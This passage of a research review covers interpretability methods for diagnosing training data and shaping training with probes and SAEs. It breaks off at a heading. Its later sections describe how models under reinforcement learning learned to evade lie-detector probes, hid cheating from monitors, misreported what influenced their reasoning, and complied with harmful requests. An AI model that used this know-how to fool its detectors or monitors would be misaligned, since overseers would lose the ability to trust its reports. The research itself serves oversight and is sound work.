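Researchers can use *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, to check data before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. To extract one, researchers have the model answer the same questions with and without the trait, and a language model scores how strongly each answer expresses it. The vector is the average activation for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it.

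The judge seems reliable in clear cases. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts that the judge had scored very differently for "evil". One agreed with the judge on 28 pairs and the other on 29.

To measure a dataset, researchers run its responses through the model before any fine-tuning. With v scaled to length 1, the projection is

projection = h·v

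where h is the average activation. A single projection means little, so they compare it with that of a similar dataset without the suspected problem. If v = (0.6, 0.8), a suspect dataset with h = (3, 4) has a projection of 5. A clean one with h = (2, 3) has a projection of 3.6, so the suspect data leans towards the trait by 1.4. The same calculation for single responses gives a list of the most suspicious samples. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations between the projections of training data and the resulting changes in behaviour.

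*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) later found a case where this fails. It tested whether harmless but false data can also cause emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. Before training, the researchers could already see that the projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose with the level of wrongness.

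They then taught the model single false facts that contradicted what it had learned about recent events, using two kinds of data for each. For the first kind, they instructed a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. But both kinds had similar persona vector scores, which reflected that the data was false but not the difference in how much harm it would do.

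The two kinds of data differed in how far they changed the model's beliefs. A truth probe on the fine-tuned models showed that misalignment was worst where a model still represented the true fact while asserting the false one. Across the facts taught with the first kind of data, this measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. However, a developer can only take this measurement after training. Before training, the model disbelieves a false fact equally whichever way the data presents it.

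Screening out every document that strongly activates such features would also remove a lot of harmless fiction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation in four open-weight models that had become misaligned. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features with a causal effect, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as pairs of instructions and responses.

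### Would a language model reading the data notice?

The obvious alternative is to have a language model read the data, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried on their false facts. GPT-4o, acting as a judge of harmful content, flagged at most 1.2% of any of these datasets, and the safety classifier Llama Guard at most 2.2%. Both flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The persona vectors did respond to the false facts, so on this task they detected something that both models missed.

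But the judges were looking for harm, not for the falsehoods that the data contained. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the language model GPT-4.1-mini graded how wrong the answers were, and misalignment rose with the wrongness it found. A reader checking for false answers could have given much the same warning as the persona vectors. Similarly, a language model checking each example in OpenAI's mixtures for security holes or bad medical advice might have found many of the 300 bad ones without a training run.

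The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied seven preference datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. For each dataset, they trained a small SAE on the difference between the two responses' *embeddings*, vectors from a separate model that summarise a text. They then estimated how much each feature affects a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

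On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, and the unsafe response often won. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory signals. Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as a method that prompts a language model to explain the labels, which missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena. However, they cite another prompting method that also found many LMArena votes at odds with safety, so the results depend on how one uses the language model.

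Rare patterns are especially hard for a language model to spot by reading. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the combinations by looking for pairs of SAE features that occurred together unusually often. A language model reading the texts found the combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. In a separate task, describing how two datasets differ, the SAE method found bigger differences than a language model did and cost between one half and one eighth as much.

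Jiang and colleagues also found that, in the post-training data of Tulu 3, an open model, mathematics prompts in a particular format had taught the model to add "I hope it is correct." Most of their comparisons used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap language model from 2025, and today's best models would probably read the data more reliably. The SAE method also relies on language models to label its features and check its findings, so in practice the two methods work together.

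The best direct comparison is in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), who retrained a model to see which method had picked the right data. They compared OLMo 2 7B, an open model, before and after preference optimization, and clustered prompts and training pairs by their shared changes in activations. From one cluster, they found that the trained model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Ordinary safety tests rarely include such additions.

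The researchers then used three methods to rank all 378,341 training pairs by how likely each was to have caused this. In the first, they averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing over 150 prompts. A pair ranked high if the difference in activations between its chosen and rejected responses pointed in the same direction. In the second, a language-model judge ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The third compared gradients, the changes to the weights that each pair would cause. The table shows how often the model gave harmful responses after the researchers removed the top-ranked pairs and retrained it. With nothing removed, the rate was 7.63%.

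| Pairs removed | Activations | Language-model judge | Gradients | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 3.48% | 3.75% | 6.78% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 3.90% | 3.10% | 8.18% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 3.61% | 5.78% | 6.67% |
| Cost of ranking | $30 | $500 | $320 | – |

The judge was best at finding the worst 3,000 pairs, and the activation method was best for the longest list. For a developer who wants to remove as little data as possible, the extra $470 for the judge is small compared with the cost of a bad training run. But the judge could search for toxicity only because the clustering had already revealed the problem. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking also needs examples of the trained model misbehaving, so it can trace misbehavior to its source but can't predict it from the data alone.

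Dolci, LMArena and the OLMo 2 data all contain labels that rank compliance above a justified refusal. A developer who knows about this fault can ask a language model to check any new dataset for it. Searching without a fixed question is still useful for finding faults that nobody has described yet.

### From small models to frontier training

The largest model in these studies is probably GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not published its size. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on only a few thousand examples at a time. The open-weight models had at most 70 billion parameters. Leading developers combine many datasets and stages in post-training, which makes the effect of one dataset harder to isolate. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview is not encouraging, because a text search of the training data explained some of the model's bad behaviour better than examining its internals did.

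Activation methods also become more expensive as models grow. Xiao and Aranguri's method runs every pair through the model that is about to be trained. If its cost is proportional to the number of weights, it rises from $30 at 7 billion weights to $500 at about 117 billion and $3,000 at 700 billion. The judge costs $500 whatever the size of the model in training. The activation method is still affordable, because a single pass of preference optimization takes about four times as much arithmetic as reading the same pairs once. Jiang and colleagues avoid the increase by using a separate model's activations to read the data. But those activations can't show what the model in training already treats as true, which mattered most in the experiments with false facts.

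Developers have less to inspect before reinforcement learning. The model writes its own attempts during training, so there are no responses to run an SAE on beforehand. Developers can examine the tasks and the grader and try both in a short trial run, but the model may not discover a way to exploit the grader until much later. The closest equivalent to diagnosing a dataset is monitoring transcripts during training, as Anthropic does with its probes.

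## Can internal signals improve what a model learns in training?

A developer who finds a fault in the training data can delete the examples that contain it. Deletion works less well when the fault appears weakly in many otherwise good examples, such as accurate answers that also flatter the user. The developer can instead keep the data and change what the model learns from it, using a measurement of the unwanted trait taken from a model's activations.

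### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Post-training usually tries to raise a reward without letting the model move too far from where it started. Written out, it looks for the response probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the starting model's probabilities π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution is the formula that also underlies the diagnosis of preference data:

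π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y a response and r its reward. Suppose that r partly rewards a concept the developer doesn't want, and that a score s measures how strongly a response shows this concept. Bhalla and colleagues subtract it:

r′ = r − λs

This correction divides each response's probability by exp(λs/β), which cancels the advantage the concept gave that response. The score s can come from a probe, a steering vector or an SAE feature, and λ sets the strength of the correction.

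For example, suppose a user asks about a mistaken theory. Response A corrects the mistake and earns a reward of 1.0 for accuracy. Response B is vaguer and earns 0.5 for accuracy, plus 0.8 because the graders liked its flattery, for a total of 1.3. Assume these are the only two possible responses, they are equally likely before training, and β is 0.5. Training on r makes B e^(0.3/0.5) ≈ 1.8 times as likely as A, so B's share rises from 50% to 65%.

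If s is 1 for B and 0 for A, setting λ to 0.8 lowers B's reward to 0.5. B is then e^(−0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.37 times as likely as A, so its share falls to 27%. Doubling λ cuts the share to 7%, because flattery now reduces the model's reward instead of leaving it unchanged. Reversing the sign of λ would strengthen the concept.

The result depends heavily on the score. If s also responds to ordinary politeness and gives A a score of 0.5, then λ = 0.8 leaves B with a 45% share. The derivation assumes that concepts contribute to the reward independently, and the method works less well when they don't.

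### Four places to intervene

Bhalla's group describes four methods as ways of "explaining away" a concept. If something else already accounts for the concept's presence in the preferred responses, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

- *Data filtering* removes the examples, or the single tokens, that score high for the concept.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "use emoji liberally". The model can then attribute the emoji to the instruction, which the developer drops after training.
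- *Steering during training* adds the concept's vector to the activations, so the model already leans towards the trait and needs to learn less of it. The developer switches the steering off afterwards.
- *Reward shaping* subtracts the score, as in the example.

Preference optimization has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction goes into the loss for each pair of responses:

loss = −log σ(m + λ(s₊ − s₋))

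The margin m measures how far training has already favoured the chosen response, and s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength of the update is σ applied to the negative of the sum in brackets. At the start m is zero, so an ordinary pair has a strength of 0.5. If the chosen response is more flattering and the correction is +2, the strength falls to 0.12. If the chosen response is less flattering and the correction is −2, the strength rises to 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs whose labels flattery can't explain.

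### Planted traits and heavy formatting

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the methods on faults they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing up goblins. To plant each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning responses to show it and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with ones in which the chosen response showed it. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to benchmark questions.

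They then repeated the preference training with each intervention, using a difference-in-means direction wherever a method needed a score or a vector. The interventions substantially reduced the traits, but filtering single tokens was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits such as overconfidence, which no particular word conveys. The experiment only tests whether the methods can work, because anyone who knew which examples were planted could have deleted them.

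The next test used a fault that nobody had planted. Preference training on the Dolci dataset makes the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A text search can count all of these, so measuring the result required no judgement. The researchers targeted one kind of formatting at a time and built the score in several ways, including linear probes and SAE features.

Token filtering and reward shaping worked best. They generally returned formatting to about its level before preference training, with little loss of accuracy on 17 reasoning and mathematics tasks. But the results varied a lot with the tool that supplied the score. Targeting one kind of formatting also usually reduced the others. For instance, a linear probe for bold text behaved more like a detector of heavy formatting overall.

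SAE features were more selective but removed less. Bhalla's group suggests that an SAE may split bold text into several features, such as one for bold text in web pages and another for bold text in scientific documents, so correcting for a single feature misses the rest. The study used text searches to filter whole examples and to place the inoculation prompts, but it left out the obvious baseline of using them as the score for reward shaping, even though a search finds bold text more reliably than any probe.

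### Restoring refusals

Some pairs in Dolci reward compliance with harmful requests. To counteract them, the researchers took the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the model's activations before preference training, and scored each response by its highest projection onto this direction. For reward shaping, they reversed the sign of these scores to strengthen refusals. For filtering, they dropped the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the chosen one.

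The table shows results for the smallest Llama model and for Tulu 3 70B, which has its own preference data. Accuracy is the average over the 17 tasks.

| | 8B: harmful responses | 8B: harmless requests answered | 8B: accuracy | 70B: harmful responses | 70B: harmless requests answered | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% | 7.4% | 88.4% | 50.7% |
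| Ordinary preference training | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% | 19.7% | 97.6% | 62.3% |
| With filtering | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 62.2% |
| With reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85.6% | 63.1% |

Reward shaping nearly eliminated harmful responses in the larger model and kept the gain in accuracy. It can push the model further than the data would, while filtering can only stop the model from learning something. However, both models refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Results were better for a model with 32 billion weights, where reward shaping cut harmful responses from 14.3% to 3.4% and the model still answered 96.4% of harmless requests.

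For many developers, filtering would be the better choice on the 70B model, because it removed three quarters of the harmful responses and reduced helpfulness less. A language model could probably have picked out the same pairs by reading them.

The other two methods did worse. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers dropped it. The first version of steering pushed the model towards compliance on the chosen responses, so that it would have to learn stronger refusals to compensate. Instead, the refusal direction had less influence on the model's behaviour afterwards, because training had partly bypassed the intervention. On the 70B model, this version only reduced harmful responses to 17.9%. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the preference against refusing, reduced them to 8.8%.

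### When the remedy fails

The same group had accurately predicted several narrower faults, such as invented links in answers on sensitive topics, but correcting them was much harder. Preference training raised the number of invented links in answers to 100 prompts from 37 to 412. The best intervention, using a text search to remove 9,732 pairs containing links, lowered it only to 354, and reward shaping lowered it to 399 at best. A score for praising users' nonsensical physics questions rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and reward shaping lowered it to 1.80. Invented links were the only one of the four narrow faults to show a statistically significant reduction.

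Bhalla and colleagues blame the assumption of independence. Flattery about physics is not independent of flattery in general, which the model learned in an earlier stage, so the preference data contains little signal specific to physics flattery to subtract.

Strengthening a trait was easier. The researchers applied reward shaping for a poetic tone to only about 6,400 pairs, all involving creative writing. The model gained 40 rating points on a creative-writing benchmark, equivalent on the usual chess scale to winning about 56% of comparisons with the ordinary version. Its reasoning scores didn't fall, and its answers to other prompts hardly changed.

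### Preventative steering and concept ablation

Steering during training comes from the work on persona vectors by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who call it *preventative steering*. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse and removes the concept from the activations during training:

h → h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), then h·v = 3 and the new activation is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along v. The model has to fit the training data without this component, so it should learn a solution that doesn't depend on the concept.

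The original studies of both methods reported success, but Bhalla's group points out that such work has mostly used small, narrow datasets with deliberately planted faults. The group had difficulty with steering on a full preference dataset, which suggests that the earlier results may not carry over easily. They did not test ablation, so it is unclear how it would do on the same data.

### Gradient routing

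An older line of work tries to control where in the network a model stores what it learns. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose which parts of the network each piece of data can update. They do this with a mask M of ones and zeros:

a → M·a + (1 − M)·stop(a)

The function stop leaves the value of a unchanged but blocks the gradient. So the model computes the same output as before, but only the parts where M is 1 learn from that piece of data.

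In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and sent the updates for the word "California" through a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also came to represent related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This effect, which they call *absorption*, matters because labels for dangerous material are never complete. A filter misses every unlabelled document, but a routed model may store what it learns from those documents in the same place as what it learns from labelled ones.

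One method for removing a capability adds spare neurons to a model, routes the unwanted data to them during training, and deletes them at the end. It was tested on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, with forests and trees as the unwanted subject. When only part of the data was labeled, the method removed the subject better than filtering did. It was also applied to a model with 700 million weights.

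A later version, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), blocks updates to chosen weights directly instead of blocking gradients at the activations. Blocking at the activations also distorts updates elsewhere in the network and lets some of the unwanted knowledge leak into weights meant to exclude it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies this approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. It trains hazardous knowledge into designated experts that a developer can then remove.

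Unlike the other methods, gradient routing needs no probe or SAE, because it builds a structure whose location the developer already knows rather than reading one that ordinary training happened to produce. The developer has to choose which capability to localize before training, so the method can't help with a fault that someone discovers halfway through.

### A probe as the reward

All the preference experiments above use fixed responses. Reinforcement learning requires grading each new response the model writes. Programs can check code and arithmetic with little compute, but checking the facts in a long answer may require a language model with web search.

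Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes. They worked with Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, marked the factual claims in Gemma's answers and looked each one up on the web.
2. The researchers trained one probe on Gemma's activations to find claims, and another to predict which claims were false.
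3. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
4. Two more probes, which had also learned from Gemini's labels, estimated whether the retraction or correction was successful.
5. The reward was the probe's estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, so a garbled response that happened to please the probe earned little.

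After 360 steps of training, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this reduction did not come from changes in what the model writes unaided:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Seeing its own corrections in the text makes it more careful afterwards | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions fix false claims | 13 |

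The last two parts depend on running the probes while the model answers and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction, so the relevant figure for someone who only wants better weights is 10%. With the same monitoring but no extra training, the original Gemma achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached when its corrections were kept out of the text.

The system also dealt properly with only about 32 of every 100 false claims. The monitoring caught 56% of them. Of the claims it caught, the system corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest.

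The cost saving is more impressive. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800, one ninetieth as much, not counting the Gemini labels used to train the probes. A cheaper judge would narrow the gap, but Gemma itself, the cheapest one available, did badly. When Gemma was asked to grade 256 attempts at each correction, the attempts it chose succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often than those the probes chose. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that it can't express when asked.

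### Did the model fool the probe?

A model trained against a probe might learn to produce activations that score well without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could influence its reward only through what it wrote.

They also looked for several signs of gaming:

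- Gemini graded the final answers, so a model that had merely learned to satisfy the probes would have shown no improvement.
- The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less.
- In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, which suggests that their general quality had not changed.
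- Most benchmark scores stayed within about a point, although the score on the MMLU exam fell from 69.2 to 67.2.
- The reward probes selected equally good corrections when they read the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's.

These checks are fairly convincing for a short run on one behaviour. Their main weakness is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the grades would not reveal errors it makes consistently. The researchers did also check its labels by hand. They accept that longer training might lead a model to evade the probe. There is a separate dispute about whether it would, and what that would mean for using probes as tests.

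### Training the written reasoning to match

Internal signals can also serve as a check on what a model writes about its own reasoning. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained models with 8 or 9 billion weights so that their written reasoning would agree with what probes detected inside them. They used three tasks:

- In two-step factual questions, such as who the mother of a singer's wife is, a probe checks whether the model represents the wife on the way to the answer.
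- In multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, a probe estimates whether the hint influenced the answer.
- In two-digit multiplication, a probe estimates whether the model really adds up the partial products that it writes down.

The untrained models often misreported what they had done. When a hint had driven the answer, Llama and Gemma acknowledged it in fewer than 30% of cases. The reward for training was

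reward = correctness + λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the text and the probe match and 0 otherwise. The reward must also include correctness, because without it a model could get perfect agreement by always using the same bad strategy and reporting it.

Hong's group measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before training, agreement was between 0.45 and 0.76, and the best training method for each model and task raised it by an average of 25.5%. The largest gain was for Gemma on the two-step questions, from 0.448 to 0.689. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points on the first two tasks and rose on multiplication. Reinforcement learning gave smaller improvements than the simplest method, which was to sample many answers, keep those where the text and the probe agreed, and fine-tune on them.

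The researchers tested whether the models had only learned to satisfy the probe. In multiplication, they replaced the written partial products with wrong numbers. Where agreement had improved, this changed the output in 29% of examples before training and 72% afterwards, so the models had begun to use the steps they wrote. In the other two tasks, similar interventions had about the same effect before and after training. There the models had changed what they reported, but their underlying computation had stayed much the same. Other interpretability tools, not used in training, also detected the improvement.

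This is good evidence against simple gaming, but the benefit for oversight is less certain. In the hint task, Qwen's most common improvement was to stop crediting hints that hadn't affected its answer. Someone monitoring a model would care more about influences the model doesn't mention. The probes were right only 83–91% of the time, and training on their labels teaches the model to agree with their mistakes. Hong and colleagues leave long reasoning, where a model combines many such skills, to future work.

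### The case for "intentional design"

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the most ambitious argument for these methods. Goodfire develops and sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these methods working. Its staff also did the research on reward shaping and on probes as rewards.

The essay describes current training as expensive guesswork, because developers can't steer it while it runs. A human expert can explain exactly what is wrong with an answer, but training reduces the explanation to a single score or preference. *Intentional design* would use interpretability to see what the model is about to learn from each example, then let it learn only what developers intend.

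Suppose a model trains on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. Goodfire compares the gradient with SAE features to estimate which features the update would strengthen. These include features for mathematics and pirate speech, and incidental ones, such as one for sentences that begin with "So". A developer could ask in plain words for less pirate talk, and the training software would leave out the matching part of the update. Eventually, a language model with a written set of principles could select what to leave out for every example.

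Goodfire says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. It therefore recommends changing what the data rewards, as reward shaping does, or supplying the trait from elsewhere, as preventative steering does, rather than working against the training process. The trouble with steering on chosen responses fits this rule well.

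The essay acknowledges that rewriting the data could fix the pirate example. Its argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where there are no responses to rewrite in advance. But intentional design needs tools that can separate one lesson from another, and the published attempts often couldn't separate bold text from tables, or flattery about physics from flattery in general. Broad traits are a more realistic target for now, and Goodfire expects to start with them.

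### What a frontier training run would need

The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion weights, and the longest probe-reward run for which Prasad's group reports results lasted 360 steps. A developer who wanted to train a leading model with an internal signal would face several further problems.

The extra compute is probably the easiest problem to deal with. For a model with N weights, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations and training on it takes about 6N. Running a frozen copy on the same token adds 2N, which raises the total by a quarter. If the run already uses a frozen copy to calculate the KL penalty, the probe can use that copy's activations with almost no extra compute. In preference optimization, developers can calculate the scores once before training and store them, as Bhalla's group did with its refusal scores. SAEs, and especially verbalizers, would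 need more compute.

Keeping the readings valid is harder. Goodfire notes that the meaning of a model's internal parts can drift during training, so a label that was right at the start may become wrong. A frozen copy of the model doesn't drift, but its readings may become less reliable on text from a model that has since learned much more. Goodfire reports that its frozen probe kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one 12-billion-weight model and one kind of error.

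Long tasks are another obstacle, because a developer would need to know which step to penalise. Prasad's probes judged short corrections, whereas a coding agent may work for hours and write hundreds of thousands of tokens. Random errors matter less in a reward than in an alarm, because they average out over many attempts, but the model will learn to exploit consistent errors. The developer would therefore need regular, independent tests of whether the behaviour itself is improving.

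None of Anthropic's system cards, OpenAI's SAE studies or Google's work on its Gemini probes describes a frontier model that was trained directly on an internal signal, though developers may do more than they publish. Anthropic says it avoided such training with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Filtering preference data would be the least disruptive way for a developer to start using internal signals in training. Bhalla and colleagues found that changes to the data or the loss fit into standard training software more easily than changes to the activations. The developer could also inspect the removed pairs before training, and compare the resulting model with one trained on data filtered by a language model.

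## Does training on internal signals ruin them for testing?

If a developer trains a model against a lie detector until the detector stops firing, the model may have become honest, or it may still lie in ways the detector misses. Researchers call the second outcome *obfuscation*. The detector's readings are the same in both cases, so a signal that helps in training may stop being useful as a test.

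### The "most forbidden technique"

The best-known version of this objection is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). An AI system produces an output by some method, and people use interpretability techniques to identify that method. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on the output, never on the method or what a technique reveals about it. Otherwise, he says, the model learns to defeat the technique, and developers can no longer see the method where they most need to. His rule covers written reasoning as well as activations.

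A made-up example shows how a developer could end up worse off even if the training partly works. Suppose 20 of 100 models are deceptive, and a detector catches 18 of them with no false alarms. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 (2.4%) are deceptive. Now suppose the developer first trains all 100 models against the detector, and 10 of the deceptive models become honest while the other 10 learn to pass. Training has halved the number of deceptive models, but all 100 models now pass, and 10% of them are deceptive.

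A second detector that played no part in the training could solve this. If it catches nine of the ten remaining deceptive models, only 1 of the 91 models that pass is deceptive, or 1.1%, compared with 2.4% without the training. The second detector has to catch at least 78% of the remaining deceptive models to match that 2.4%. Much of the dispute is about whether a developer can count on having such a detector.

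### Replies from Nanda and Goodfire

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda defends the research without claiming that developers of frontier models should use the results, and doesn't expect them to do so soon, because it would complicate their training software. Since all training optimises for an imperfect measure of good behaviour, Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as ensuring that a model doesn't behave well only because it recognises that it is being watched.

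Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet a test worth protecting. He trusts no existing lie detector and considers the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards experimental. But a detector that is too poor for testing a model may also be poor for training it.

Commenters on the post objected that the order of the checks matters. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations, but one who trains on the activations has no deeper layer left to check. One commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved that it causes obfuscation. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes, Activation Oracles or a probe for a different concept may still work.

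In an essay on intentional design, Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath more specifically suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. McGrath agrees that naive training against a probe teaches the model to evade the probe. Tools used at every training step have to use little compute, which suits SAEs. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower tools such as Activation Oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath calls all such solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

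McGrath also acknowledges that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a change that defeats one could defeat several. The tools McGrath would reserve for testing also have a mixed record so far. For example, on the model organism that prints a section sign, the Activation Oracle did little better than the model it was built from.

### Two ways to get a low score

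The pressure training puts on a detector depends on how the detector's score is used. One way is to add the score to the loss and calculate how each weight affects it. The earlier two-number probe, 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 3.5, gives a harmful response at (3, 2) a score of 1.5. The gradient gives a direction to move the activation that lowers the score. If training moves the activation to (2.4, 2.4), the score falls to −1.1 and the probe no longer fires, but the response could be the same as before.

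Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, and the update is

change in weights ∝ (reward − λs) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here s is the probe's score, λ is the strength of the penalty, and the last factor is the change to the weights that makes this response more likely. The score only affects how strongly training encourages or discourages the response, and contains no information about how to produce the same response with different activations. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) prove this for standard reinforcement learning methods in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

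The model can still learn to write responses that happen to score low. Suppose it has three ways to do a coding task:

| Response | Task reward | Probe score | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Cheating that the probe mostly misses | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Training favours cheating that the probe mostly misses when the penalty is weak, and honesty when it is stronger. But if the probe gave some form of cheating a score of zero, no penalty on that score would be strong enough to discourage it. A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point helps in that case, as long as the starting model rarely cheats in that way.

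### When lie detectors produced honesty, and when they didn't

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested a plausible way for a company to save money on labelling. Careful fact-checkers are expensive, and cheaper labellers may prefer a pleasant lie. The company could pay for careful checks on a small part of its data, train a lie detector on the checked data, and use it to warn the cheaper labellers about possible lies in the rest.

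Cundy and Gleave built 65,000 examples, each with a question, a truthful response and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive response says no. They trained a linear probe to detect lies on 5% of the examples and simulated the labellers for the rest. A truthful response scored 1, a lie that the probe caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2.

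They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. With DPO, the model learned from the fixed pairs of responses. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to each question and their rewards were compared. These rewards came from a reward model trained on the same labels. The table shows three of the runs.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's responses |
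|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% of the model's responses when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

Given the rewards, the GRPO models must have learned which lies the detector misses, rather than simply lying more. If a detector catches a share p of lies, a random lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which is more than the 1 for telling the truth only if p is below one third. At p = 0.57, a random lie earns about 0.3, so a model that lied indiscriminately would have done worse than an honest one. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the models nearly always evaded the detector they had trained with. A model that learns from fixed pairs cannot try out lies and keep the successful ones.

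The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to around 90% undetected lies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The difference was much smaller with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

The detector in this study, like the reward probes of Prasad and colleagues, read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained models must have fooled it through what they wrote. Using a frozen copy therefore prevents models from evading a detector by changing their activations, but not by changing what they write.

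Many of the lies that didn't set off the alarm still scored higher than truthful responses did. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms. So after training, a developer should look at the whole distribution of scores, not just the number of alarms.

The researchers used one dataset, simulated labellers and models with at most 8 billion weights. They expect detectors to work better on larger models, but they also expect those models to need fewer examples of successful lies to learn from. They note that developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak KL penalties, which would remove one of the conditions that kept the models in the study honest.

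### A deception probe in reinforcement learning

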